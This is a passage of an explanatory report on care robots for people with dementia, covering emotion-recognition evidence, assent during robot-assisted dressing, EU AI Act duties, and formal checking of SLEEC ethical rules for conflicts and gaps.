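Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026), in *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, asked healthy participants to make positive, negative and neutral expressions. They describe the evidence for using such software in health care as limited. A deliberate frown for a camera is a clean test of whether software can recognise a frown, but recognising one is much harder when a resident's face is half hidden by a jumper. Kamiya, Osawa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring emotion recognition in patients with mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer’s dementia*, came closer to real conditions by filming 30 patients during group rehabilitation that included aerobic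 exercise, cognitive training and creative activities.

People of different cultures may also show distress differently, and a single accuracy figure can hide this. Comparing the Rhode Island study with the Kokoro Sensor study, from a Japanese university, would not show whether either product works equally well for American and Japanese residents, because the studies used different software, tasks and kinds of participant. The supplier has to test one product on both groups and report the results separately. Suppose specificity is 95 per cent for one half of the residents and 85 per cent for the other. The average is still 90 per cent, but the second group gets three times as many false alarms. With the other figures as before, 46 per cent of alarms would be right in the first group and 22 per cent in the second.

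### Assent

Consent usually means a decision by someone who understands what she is agreeing to. Assent is agreement in the moment, which a person with dementia can often give or refuse even when she cannot weigh the whole decision. Townsend and colleagues' robot collects assent by voice or touch screen, and a user's withholding it is grounds for the robot to stop dressing her.

A yes is easy to record, but much of what happens during dressing is neither yes nor no. The project team has to decide how the robot treats each case:

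| What happens | What the robot records | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| She says yes, or reaches for the garment it is holding up | Assent to this garment | Begins, and keeps watching her |
| She says nothing | No assent | Waits, shows her the garment and asks once more, then puts it down and calls a carer |
| She talks about something else, or says yes and then no | No assent | Asks a shorter question and offers two garments to choose from |
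| She pulls her arm away or pushes at the sleeve | Withdrawal of assent | Stops, and makes her comfortable |
| Her daughter says yes for her | The daughter's opinion | Still asks her |

How the robot should interpret silence depends on the action. Treating silence as agreement to being dressed would make the robot faster, but it could then dress a woman who had not heard the question. If the robot asks a fallen user whether to call for help and she does not answer, she may be unconscious, and waiting for her agreement could be fatal.

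Confusion is harder to recognise because a confused person can still give what sounds like a clear answer. Some people say yes to everything. The robot can check for this by asking "Shall I put this on?" and, a little later, "Shall I leave it off?" If the person says yes to both, the robot can learn very little from a yes, and a carer who knows them should take over. The robot should use this check only occasionally because repeating it for every garment would be maddening.

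Assent also applies only to a particular garment and occasion. A person who accepts help with a cardigan has not yet accepted help with trousers, or with the cardigan the next day. The robot should record what the person agreed to and when, and ask again after a long pause or before moving to another garment.

She must be able to withdraw her assent without words. The robot's cameras already track her limbs, so it could notice her arm moving against the sleeve. It may not be able to tell refusal from pain, stiffness or a tremor, but, as with crying, it should stop, then ask. Engineers can often avoid a difficult sensing problem by choosing a response that suits every likely cause.

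Wrongly detecting assent is also more serious than missing it, because the robot then handles the person's body against her will, whereas a missed yes makes dressing take longer. A test should therefore concentrate on refusals, silences and muddled replies, and count how often the robot goes ahead. As with any test of a prohibition, a convincing result takes hundreds of trials.

### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

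A robot that looks for distress also has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act applies to suppliers who put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a British company that sells its dressing robot to a home in Dublin has to comply.

Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the Act counts a system as emotion recognition only if it identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces, posture and voice. Heart rate probably counts too, as it is a physiological characteristic. A robot that reads only a written transcript of the woman's words falls outside the definition. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* adds that detecting a physical state such as pain or fatigue does not fall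 under the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. A supplier might therefore prefer to call its detector a pain detector, though the same camera would affect the woman's privacy in the same way.

The Act's provisions start at different times. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

| Provision | Applies from |
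|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition systems, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products covered by Annex I, the list of EU product laws | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to inform is already in force, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. It falls on the deployer, the organisation using the system, which here would normally be the care home. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the deployer must also process any personal data in line with EU data protection law. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* notes that informing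 people under this duty does not replace telling them what data protection law requires.

According to the law firm Covington, the draft guidelines require that people receive the information by their first exposure, in writing, by icon, aloud or in some combination. One notice may satisfy that requirement even if a resident forgets it within hours. A considerate home would have the robot remind her, in a sentence she has helped to choose.

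While the Act was still a proposal, Townsend and colleagues wrote a rule about informing the user. The Act's duty is wider because it covers everyone exposed to the system, including a visiting daughter.

High-risk status will bring heavier duties, such as risk management, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act gives no figure for accuracy, so it does not settle whether a detector whose alarms are right 30 per cent of the time is good enough. Under the amended Act, a robot put on the market before the high-risk duties begin is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, which may affect homes run by a local council.

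### A robot that also sees staff

The EU AI Act prohibits emotion recognition only in certain settings, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. The workplace is one of them, but Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* reports that the ban does not cover people who are present at a workplace but do not work there, such as shop customers. Care home residents appear to be in the same position, so the workplace ban would not stop a home from looking for signs of distress in them.

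Her carers do work there, and when one helps the robot with a difficult sleeve, the camera and microphone pick up his face and voice as well as hers. If the software infers that he is irritated, the home may be breaking the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, which has applied since February 2025. Wolters Kluwer notes that the ban covers employers who use such systems and that "workplace" is defined broadly, so a private house probably counts while a paid carer is working in it.

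The exception offers limited help. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* describes it as covering systems used for medical or safety reasons. A home could argue that it detects residents' distress for medical reasons, but would find it much harder to explain why that requires recording a carer's mood.

The safest course is for the software never to analyse the carer's emotions. A watch on the resident's wrist measures only the resident, but it is also the sensor most likely to confuse distress with effort. A camera gives other clues, but the software must first identify which face is the resident's. It could follow the person whose arm is in the sleeve, which avoids storing carers' faces to recognise them. When two people talk at once, their voices are harder to separate, so the software should discard the sound.

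A manager may instead want the robot to identify carers who lose their temper, since this could protect residents and the robot is in the room when no other witness is. The ban rules out inferring a carer's anger from his voice. The law is less clear on whether a manager may sort a log of a resident's distress by who was on shift, because the log records only the resident's emotions but the manager would use it to judge the carer. The home should settle this with its staff before the robot arrives, partly because carers who feel watched may switch it off.

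A requirement for this could read:

> The robot infers emotions only for the resident it is assisting. It stores no emotion score for anyone else and deletes recordings of other people's faces and voices without analysing them for emotion. Before it starts, it tells everyone in the room that it will look for signs of distress in the resident.

A tester can check that the robot scores only the resident's distress by having an actor play a carer in 20 dressing sessions and sound furious in half of them. The tester then searches the logs for any score attached to the actor, and compares the resident's scores in the furious sessions with her scores in the others. If she stayed calm throughout but her scores rose whenever the actor shouted, the robot has been attributing the actor's emotion to her.

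## Finding conflicts and gaps in a set of rules

Even when its sensors work correctly, a robot can have no acceptable action if one of its rules requires what another forbids. People easily miss such conflicts when writing rules, so researchers have built software that searches for them and some other faults. The software needs every rule to have one exact meaning, which ordinary English doesn't guarantee.

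### How a rule is written

Engineers at York designed the SLEEC language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred "unless" to the "if-then-else" of ordinary programming. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, define the language in full. A rule has this form, with the optional parts in square brackets:

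> when *event* [and *condition*] then *response* [within *time*] [otherwise *response*] [unless *condition* [then *response*]]

The ALMI kitchen robot's meal reminder uses most of these parts:

| Part | What it does | In the meal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Makes the rule apply | MealTime |
| Response | Names the event that must follow | InformUser |
| Deadline | Limits how long the robot may take | within 10 minutes |
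| Defeater | Cancels or replaces the response | unless userOccupied |
| Replacement | Names what the robot does instead | then RemindLater |

Events start with a capital letter and measures with a lowercase letter. A measure can be a yes or no, a number, or a step on a scale such as low, medium and high. An "otherwise" clause gives a fallback if the robot misses a deadline.

The SLEEC language allows only one event per response, and this affects the person receiving care. In Townsend and colleagues' curtain rule, the robot refuses and explains why, but the SLEEC version has only the event RefuseRequest. The robot will give the explanation only if a programmer remembers to build it into that event.

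The robot also reads its measures once, immediately after the trigger. Suppose a woman is dressed when she asks for daylight but takes off her blouse 20 seconds later. The rule gives the robot 60 seconds to open the curtains, and it must still open them.

Finally, every ban needs a time limit, because a ban without one would disable the action permanently. The experts who tried the language found this requirement restrictive. It also makes some considerate rules hard to write, such as one that forbids the robot to resume dressing the woman while she is crying.

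### What "unless" means

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* argues that "Open the curtains unless she is undressed" covers only the case where she is dressed, and that listeners infer for themselves that the robot must leave them closed if she is undressed. The evidence is that a speaker can add "and if she is undressed, it depends how upset she is" without contradiction. A defeater (an "unless" condition) that specifies no response of its own therefore leaves the robot free to open the curtains or leave them closed.

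Rules with two defeaters are harder, because there are at least two ways to read them:

- In the York language, the last "unless" whose condition is true decides what the robot does.
- In the nested reading, which *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* adopts, a later "unless" counts only if all the earlier ones are true as well.

Townsend and colleagues' curtain rule, which has an exception for an undressed user and then one for a highly distressed user, gives the same result under the York and nested readings. The readings could differ only when the user is dressed and highly distressed. In that case, the York reading applies the last clause and the nested reading stops at the first, but both clauses have the robot open the curtains.

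A rule for the same dressing robot does reveal it. When the user falls, the robot calls support within one minute, unless she does not assent, unless there is an emergency. Neither "unless" clause specifies its own response.

| Does she assent? | Emergency? | York reading | Nested reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Must call | Must call |
| No | No | No duty to call | No duty to call |
| Yes | Yes | No duty to call | Must call |
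| No | Yes | No duty to call | No duty to call |

In the third row, a woman has fallen, is in an emergency and wants help, but under the York reading the robot has no duty to call. The fourth row is wrong under both readings because the rule should require assent only when there is no emergency, as Getir Yaman and colleagues explain. In English, most people would take "unless there is an emergency" as an exception to the part about assent, but under both formal readings it is one more reason for the duty to lapse.

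Adding "then call support within one minute" after "emergency" fixes the rule, because the robot must then call in both emergency rows, whichever reading the software uses. Rule-writers could avoid most such problems by giving every "unless" its own response. They can also order the conditions so that whenever a later one is true, the earlier ones are too. Another of the robot's rules does this with a deadline that gets shorter below 19 degrees and again below 17. Every reading of that rule gives the same result, because a room below 17 degrees is also below 19.

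### Two ways of checking

The York team's toolkit, SLEEC-TK, compares rules two at a time. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) describes it as an editor combined with a checker. The toolkit translates each rule into tock-CSP, a process algebra (a notation for systems that interact through events). An event called "tock" marks each passing second.

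Each rule becomes a small process that waits for its trigger, reads its measures, and then requires or blocks certain events. The FDR model checker runs two of these processes side by side, and an event they share can happen only when both allow it. FDR searches every possible sequence of events for a point where no event is possible or only time can pass. If it finds one, the rules conflict, and FDR prints a counterexample listing the steps that led there.

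The same method finds redundant rules. If one rule requires the robot to announce lunch within ten minutes and another requires it to announce lunch at some point, a robot that obeys the first always obeys the second, so the group can delete the second.

Checking rules in pairs can miss conflicts that involve three or more. Suppose one rule requires the robot to either fetch a blanket or call a carer when a resident is cold, another keeps it out of her bedroom at night, and a third forbids calls at night. The robot can follow any two of these rules, but it can't follow all three if she is cold in her bedroom at night. Feng and colleagues therefore check the whole set together. Their software translates the rules into first-order logic, and a checker called LEGOS searches for a sequence of events and measures that satisfies them all.

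This approach can also find faults that have nothing to do with rules clashing, provided that people write down what they fear and what the robot is for:

| Fault | What the checker looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A situation in which the rules leave the robot no way to obey them all | One rule requires a call that another forbids |
| Redundancy | A rule whose removal would allow nothing new | A second, looser lunch rule |
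| Insufficiency | A feared event that can happen although the robot obeys every rule | Nobody ever tells the user that lunch is ready |
| Over-restrictiveness | A purpose that the robot cannot achieve without breaking a rule | The robot can never summon help for an unconscious user |

Let *R* be all the rules joined by "and", *c* a concern, and *p* a purpose. The rules are insufficient if *R* ∧ *c* has a solution, and over-restrictive if *R* ∧ *p* has none. A rule *r* is redundant if the other rules joined with "not *r*" have no solution.

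Neither method is fast in every case. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* proves that, even without deadlines, deciding whether a duty follows from a set of rules is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a robot to have tens of rules rather than hundreds, so this may matter little in practice.

### A fall and a fire alarm

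Calinescu and colleagues apply both methods to three rules for the ALMI robot: the meal reminder, a smoke rule and a fall rule. The smoke rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The fall rule requires it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor. If she does not assent, the robot must refrain from calling for a set period.

The meal reminder rule shares no event with the other two, so it cannot conflict with them. It does leave a gap, because the robot must issue RemindLater if the user is busy when lunch is due, but none of the three rules requires it to remind her later. A woman with memory problems could therefore go without lunch even though the robot obeyed all three rules. The software would report this as insufficiency if somebody had entered "she never hears about lunch" as a concern.

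The smoke and fall rules conflict. If a woman falls and refuses help, and a smoke alarm goes off, the smoke rule requires the robot to call and the fall rule forbids it. How long can the ban on calling last before this becomes a problem?

Let *B* be the length of the ban and *D* the time allowed for the call after a smoke alarm, which is two minutes here. Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in their table of rules but three minutes in their prose. The calculation below uses four minutes and also shows the result for three.

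Suppose the fall comes first and the alarm sounds *s* minutes later. The robot may not call until minute *B*, and has to call by minute *s* + *D*. It can obey both rules only if

*B* ≤ *s* + *D*

The worst case is an alarm immediately after the fall, when *s* is 0. The ban is therefore safe in this order if it lasts no longer than *D*, which is two minutes. A ban of exactly two minutes is still safe because the robot can call at the moment it ends. With a four-minute ban, the robot cannot obey both rules if the alarm comes in the first two minutes after the fall. If the alarm comes later, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time.

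Now suppose the alarm comes first. The woman falls *f* minutes later, before the robot has called, and refuses help. The call is due by minute *D*, but the ban lasts until minute *f* + *B*, so the robot can obey both rules only if

*f* + *B* ≤ *D*

This is much stricter. However short the ban is, a fall just before the deadline will break the condition.

| Length of ban | Fall first: conflict if the alarm sounds | Alarm first: conflict if she falls before the robot has called |
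|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes (table) | Less than 2 minutes after the fall | At any time |
| 3 minutes (prose) | Less than 1 minute after the fall | At any time |
| 2 minutes | Never | At any time after the moment of the alarm |
| 1 minute | Never | More than 1 minute after the alarm |

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. This solves the problem when the fall comes before the alarm, which is the order they describe, but only partly solves it when the alarm comes first. If the alarm sounds at noon and the woman falls and refuses help 90 seconds later, the ban prevents the robot from calling until 30 seconds after its deadline.

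A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this. The rules still conflict under Getir Yaman and colleagues' definition, which covers any pair of rules that can lead to a dead end, even one that a quick robot could avoid. The events occur in the same order in their firefighting drone example. A low battery requires the drone to fly home within a minute, an alarm 13 seconds later bans it from flying home for five minutes, and FDR reports a dead end 47 seconds after the alarm.

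In their description of the robot's software, Calinescu and colleagues sensibly let a smoke alarm override the ban, but the written rules omit this priority, so a check of those rules can't account for it. The group could add a measure for an active smoke alarm and start the ban only when no alarm is active. Together with limiting the ban to at most two minutes, this would cover both orders. The checker would also need the information that the measure is true after an alarm. Otherwise it would treat the two as unrelated, test the impossible case in which the alarm has sounded but the measure is false, and keep reporting a conflict.

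### A user who does not answer

The whole-set check finds a worse fault in the fall rule. An unconscious woman cannot assent, and the robot treats her silence as a lack of assent, so the rule forbids it to call for help when she most needs it. This is over-restrictiveness, because no sequence of events lets the robot call for help because an unresponsive user has fallen.

Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by adding a measure called userResponsive. The ban now applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent. If she is unresponsive, the robot must call within four minutes. The robot tests responsiveness by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

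The repair saves the unconscious woman but leaves other cases open, partly because the robot reads its measures only once:

| What happens after the fall | What the repaired rule requires |
|---|---|
| She refuses, then loses consciousness after 20 seconds | No call for the remaining 40 seconds, and no duty to call after that |
| She refuses, then changes her mind after 20 seconds | No call for 40 seconds, and no duty to call after that |
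| She refuses and is still on the floor an hour later | Nothing more, unless the robot registers a new fall |
| She groans but says nothing | A ban or a call, depending on whether the detector counts a groan as a response |
| She asks for her daughter instead | Nothing about the daughter |

The second row is especially odd, since the ban is there to respect her wishes.

Timing is also a problem, because the language treats every measure as available at once, but the robot needs several seconds to ask a question and wait for a reply. If its software treats her as responsive by default, the robot starts the ban before she has had time to speak. If the default is unresponsive, the robot must call even if she then says clearly that she is fine.

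Splitting the rule in two would be better. When the robot finds her on the floor, it asks whether she wants help. When she answers, or 30 seconds pass without an answer, the rule about calling applies. If she refuses, the robot asks again every minute while she stays on the floor, and calls if she stops answering. She may find this irritating, so the group would have to decide how often the robot should ask a competent adult who has already refused help.

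### How well the checkers work

Getir Yaman and colleagues asked five experts, with backgrounds in ethics, law, psychology and engineering, to write rules for a dressing robot and a firefighting drone. The researchers added some rules of their own and checked both sets:

| | Dressing robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Rules checked | 21 | 17 |
| Conflicting pairs | 3 | 8 |
| Redundant pairs | 6 | 22 |
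| Rules left after repair | 16 | 9 |

The experts agreed that every reported fault was real. But the dressing robot's conflicts arose because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's capabilities. The experts resolved each conflict by deleting a rule. The tool helped clean up the rules, but the study offers little evidence of how well it helps people handle a real disagreement, such as whether a refusal should delay an emergency call.

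A conflict can also go undetected when people use different names for the same action. If the lawyer writes CallEmergencySupport and the nurse writes RingForHelp, the checker treats them as unrelated actions and won't report a conflict when one is required and the other is banned. A group should agree on a list of names before anyone writes a rule.

Eight of the experts' 14 rules for the dressing robot required capabilities that it lacked, although the researchers had encouraged the experts to imagine new ones.

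Feng and colleagues report that the whole-set method found 62 faults in the 233 rules their group wrote for nine systems. *LEGOS-SLEEC* reports 40 faults for an experiment that also produced 233 rules. The difference is unexplained, but the first count means about one fault for every four rules, and the second about one for every six. Either rate is a good reason to run a check, particularly as specialists wrote the rules.

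A report of a fault is only useful if people can understand it. The early version of LEGOS-SLEEC listed the value of every measure at every step. In its report on the ALMI conflict, only three of the 15 values helped people understand the problem, so the developers removed the rest. They then tested the old and new reports with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. All four were faster with the new version.

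But each person used the two versions on different systems, so part of the gain may come from easier cases. On the ALMI conflict, the doctor took 1.50 (apparently minutes) and the psychologist 6.27 with the old report, while the two people with the new one took 2.36 and 2.42. With four people, differences between individuals can easily outweigh the effect of the tool.

### Asking a language model to explain the fault

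FDR's output is even harder to read. For two conflicting rules about a fall, it lists the fall, the emergency level twice, and then a string of tocks. A lawyer would have to work out from this that the robot is stuck because one rule requires a call within two minutes and the other forbids calling for two minutes.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that gives this output to a large language model, along with the rules, their formal translation and a description of the robot. The model explains the situation in plain language, lists the rules involved and suggests two repairs. FDR still finds the conflict, so a poor explanation wastes time but cannot by itself make a faulty set of rules pass the check.

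They tested the tool with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair four faults that the researchers had planted in a set of rules, once with the language model and once without:

| Rules | Help | Faults repaired | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI robot | None | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 6 |
| ALMI robot | Language model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
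| Forest drone | None | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 8 |
| Forest drone | Language model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |

Kleijwegt and colleagues report that the language model cut the average time per repaired fault by 63 per cent, from 12.5 minutes to about 4.7. The result is based on only four sessions, one of which finished right at the time limit. Both groups used the model in their first session and worked without it in their second. Practice should have helped them in the second session, which makes the result more convincing, but they may also have been tired by then. Participants liked the model's explanations, though some of the rules it suggested had faulty syntax.

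The study counted a repair as successful if the conflict disappeared. That is a low standard, because deleting a rule always removes its conflicts, and the model can suggest "remove rule" as a repair. For example, the quickest way to reconcile the smoke and fall rules is to delete the exception for a woman who refuses help. The rules would then pass the check but no longer account for her refusal. Someone who represents the user should therefore have to approve each repair, even when its explanation is clear.

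### Rules in NASA's requirements tool

FRET is a NASA tool for writing and checking requirements, mainly for systems where a fault could kill people. *SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) extends it to accept SLEEC rules, so a supplier can check them together with ordinary engineering requirements. The extension also adds timings such as "until" and "never", which could express a ban that lasts as long as a woman is crying.

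The extension turns a rule with *n* defeaters into *n* + 1 separate requirements. The curtain rule becomes three:

1. If she asks and is not undressed, open the curtains.
2. If she asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, refuse and explain.
3. If she asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open the curtains.

This is the nested reading, although the extension starts from the York syntax. A supplier who moves a rule from SLEEC-TK to FRET may therefore change what the robot must do, even if the rule's wording stays the same. Before moving any rule with two or more defeaters, the supplier should write out every combination of conditions, as in the table for the fall rule, and compare the results.

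FRET also applies a stricter test called realizability. Requirements are consistent if they can all hold in some situation, but they are realizable only if a robot could meet them whatever happens around it. Mirani and colleagues give the example of a nursing home robot that must never open a window when it is freezing outside, but must open it when a resident asks, unless she is undressed. These rules are consistent because the robot can obey both on a warm day, but they are not realizable because the resident may ask while dressed on a freezing day.

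The repair makes the robot respond to her request only when it is not freezing. The set of rules then passes, and FRET generates 13 test cases from it. But the repaired rule gives the robot nothing to do if she asks when it is freezing. The robot could stay silent, and she might ask three more times before concluding that it is broken.

The difference between the two tests matters for the dressing robot as well. If dressing is interrupted, one rule gives the user two minutes to agree to try again. Only after that does the robot call support, and only if she assents. Another rule has the robot call within one minute if she falls. Suppose dressing is interrupted, and ten seconds later she falls and wants help. Unless she agrees to try again, the first rule blocks the call for almost two minutes, which is past the second rule's deadline.

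Getir Yaman and colleagues report no conflict between these rules. This follows from their definition, because the woman on the floor could agree to resume dressing, which would lift the block. But the robot cannot make her agree, so the pair would fail a realizability test that treated her agreement as outside the robot's control. The FRET extension cannot yet run this test on the rule as written, because it does not support "otherwise". It also lacks checks for redundancy and insufficiency, so for now a careful supplier would need more than one tool.

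### Consistent rules can still be unkind

If any of these checkers finds no problems, the rules are free of the faults it looked for, but they may still be unkind. For example, a rule that has the robot ignore a crying resident for five minutes conflicts with no other rule if none of them mentions crying.

The labels on the rules are not much help either. Getir Yaman and colleagues print labels for ten of the rules in their two studies, and many rules carry more than one:

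| Label | Dressing robot (6 rules) | Drone (4 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 5 | 2 |
| Legal | 3 | 2 |
| Empathetic | 2 | 1 |
| Cultural | 2 | 1 |
| Social | 1 | 0 |

Four of the ten rules are empathetic, cultural or both. The ten are a selection from 38, so the share in the full sets could be quite different. The curtain rule, one of the four, has the labels "cultural" and "empathetic". Townsend and colleagues had labelled its exceptions "ethical" and "social", so even closely connected researchers can categorise the same rule differently.

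The checkers ignore these labels. One of the rules marked "empathetic" sets deadlines for dressing to keep the user from getting cold. If she is underdressed when dressing starts, the robot must finish within two minutes, or within 60 seconds if the room is below 17 degrees. But a robot could meet the deadline by forcing a sleeve over a stiff elbow, and a woman with arthritis might prefer to be cold for another minute. The whole-set check could report this danger if somebody entered "the robot pulls the sleeve while she resists" as a concern.

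## Making the robot follow the rules and verifying that it does

Once the rules are consistent, engineers still have to make the robot follow them. They can check a model of the robot against the rules before they finish its software. They can also add software that applies the rules while the robot operates, which is called runtime enforcement.

### Comparing the design with the rules

The York researchers model robots in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. An engineer draws the robot's states, such as "idle" and "dressing", and connects them with arrows that show what moves the robot from one state to another. The diagram can include time limits. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the notation SLEEC-TK uses for rules, so the FDR model checker can compare the robot model with the rules.

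Getir Yaman and colleagues define what it means for a robot to conform to a rule. FDR takes every sequence of events that the model can produce, ignores the events that the rule does not mention, and checks that the rule allows what is left. If *E* is the set of events in the rule, every sequence *t*₁ of the model needs a sequence *t*₂ of the rule such that

*t*₁ ↾ *E* = *t*₂ ↾ *E*

where ↾ *E* means "keep only the events in *E*". The timing and the values of the measures must match as well. The robot may do anything else it likes in between.

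Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the check with an invented design for the ALMI kitchen robot. Its engineers have mistakenly put finishing the current task ahead of responding to an emergency. The rule gives the robot four minutes to call for help after a fall, unless the user does not assent. FDR finds this sequence, in which each tock stands for a minute:

| What happens | Tocks since the fall |
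|---|---|
| Lunch is due, the user is free, and the robot tells her | |
| A minute later, the robot starts to fetch the ingredients | |
| The user falls | 0 |
| The robot abandons the ingredients | 3 |
| The robot establishes that she assents, and calls emergency support | 5 |

Five tocks is one more than the rule allows, so the design fails. The tock before the fall does not count.

Calinescu and colleagues describe the robot as finishing its task first, but in the sequence it gives up on the ingredients after three minutes. The other two minutes pass between abandoning the task and making the call. If *a* is the time the robot takes to drop its task and *c* is the time it then needs to call, the design has to satisfy

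*a* + *c* ≤ 4

If *c* is two minutes, the robot must drop the ingredients within two minutes of the fall. An engineer who only shortened the fetching task might not notice that something else takes up half of the available time.

Counting in whole minutes can also understate a delay by almost a minute. If the user falls just after one tock and the robot calls just before the fifth tock after that, only four tocks separate the two events. The design would pass, although she had been on the floor for almost five minutes. Counting in seconds would reduce this error to about a second, but the checker would have to search many more steps. Getir Yaman and colleagues warn that a large model can have too many states for FDR to search, and that FDR is not optimised for models that include time.

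### Five rules for the dressing robot

Getir Yaman and colleagues also checked a model of the dressing robot. Their repairs had left 16 rules, but only five referred to things the modelled robot could do, so they checked those five. The model broke one of them.

The violated rule blocks a support call for up to two minutes after dressing is interrupted. An engineer had separately required every support call to connect within one minute. In FDR's counterexample, the user has fallen and agrees to a call, the robot starts calling, and dressing is then interrupted. The rule now blocks the call past its one-minute deadline.

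A domain expert agreed that one minute was too strict, and the researchers concluded that the design should allow longer. That fix is a poor fit when a woman has fallen, because a slower call could break the rule about falls, which also has a one-minute limit. It would be better to add an exception for falls to the dressing rule.

The counterexample also shows dressing starting *after* the fall. The model runs its dressing and monitoring software in parallel, and none of the rules printed in the paper stops the robot from starting to dress someone who is lying on the floor. FDR does not report this as a fault because it checks the robot only against the rules it is given.

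The paper's prose description of the model also contradicts the curtain rule. In the prose, the robot refuses to open the curtains for a highly distressed user, but the rule requires it to open them. The model passed the FDR check for this rule, so the mistake is probably in the prose, but an engineer who worked from the prose would build a robot that breaks the rule.

### Applying the rules while the robot works

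A design check ends before the robot meets anybody. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes SLEEC@run.time, a layer of software that runs alongside the robot's own control software. It repeats four steps:

1. **Monitor.** It collects readings from the robot's sensors and turns them into conditions that the rules can use, such as "the user is not exercising".
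2. **Analyse.** When a condition changes, it runs the rules to see which of them apply.
3. **Plan.** The same run produces a list of obligations, such as "encourage the user".
4. **Execute.** It translates each obligation into tasks and passes them to the robot's control software, which carries them out in place of whatever it had planned.

The rules are an executable model called an abstract state machine, which is a list of instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, make these changes". The model can also contain statements that must always be true, one of which stops the robot from having to open and close a door at the same time.

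The robot can switch tasks only when it is stable enough to do so safely. If it is carrying a patient's lunch when a rule requires it to do something else, it may need to put the tray down first.

### Rule S2 during a training session

The rehabilitation robot's rule S2 applies during exercise sessions. If the patient is not exercising, the robot waits for one minute and shows the next exercise. Three exceptions follow, in this order:

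- unless he did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case the robot encourages him
- unless it has already encouraged him, in which case it asks on its screen how he wants to go on
- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it tells him that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse

Suppose that Mr Conti, a hypothetical patient, is supposed to do ten leg raises:

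| Situation | Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He does all ten | No | No | No | Wait a minute, then show the next exercise |
| He stops at six | Yes | No | No | Encourage him |
| He stops again after encouragement, because his knee hurts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

In the third situation, all three "unless" clauses are true, so the robot follows the last one. If his knee were fine, the second clause would be the last true one, so the robot would ask whether he wanted, say, a longer rest or some water.

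However, SLEEC@run.time uses the nested reading of "unless", in which a false clause rules out every later one. The York reading would treat Mr Conti differently in some cases:

| Situation | SLEEC@run.time | York reading |
|---|---|---|
| He stops at six because his knee hurts, and has had no encouragement yet | Encourages him | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |
| He does all ten, but his knee hurts | Shows the next exercise | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |
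| He needed encouragement, but then did all ten | Shows the next exercise | Asks how he wants to go on |

The York reading is better in the first two rows, and the nested reading is better in the third.

The researchers deliberately ordered the clauses so that the robot encourages the patient before it considers a physical problem. This order is meant to help the robot distinguish pain from a passing lack of motivation and avoid interrupting the session needlessly. That reasoning applies to the first row but not to the second. If a patient finishes every set despite pain, the robot never reaches the clause about the nurse. The robot's ordinary software handles severe problems, but it may not count a sore knee as one.

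The rule about reminding patients to eat has a similar weakness. The robot must alert a nurse if a patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), but this clause comes after the clauses about being asleep and being in the dreaming stage of sleep. So a patient who is awake and at the same risk only gets a reminder to eat.

Moving the medical condition out of the chain and into its own rule would make both rules safer. For S2, the new rule would suspend the session and alert a nurse whenever the exercises caused a physical problem. The rest of S2 would apply only when there was no such problem.

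### Why S2 counts as empathetic

The researchers label S2 "ethical" and "empathetic" because it protects the patient's well-being while respecting his autonomy. This is a broad use of "empathetic", since none of the conditions in S2 refers to an emotion and the robot never has to work out why the patient stopped. Any empathy in the rule lies in the order of the responses. The robot tries a kind word first, then asks a question, and then calls somebody.

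Five of the nine rules are labelled "empathetic", and only one of those has no other label. Under that rule, if a patient complains of tiredness while exercising, the robot encourages him, unless he prefers to exercise in silence. But these patients have diabetes, and tiredness can be a sign of low blood sugar. The robot receives glucose readings from the patient's smart watch, but the rule does not use them. A physiotherapist would probably check the reading before encouraging the patient to continue.

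### What four experts thought of the rules

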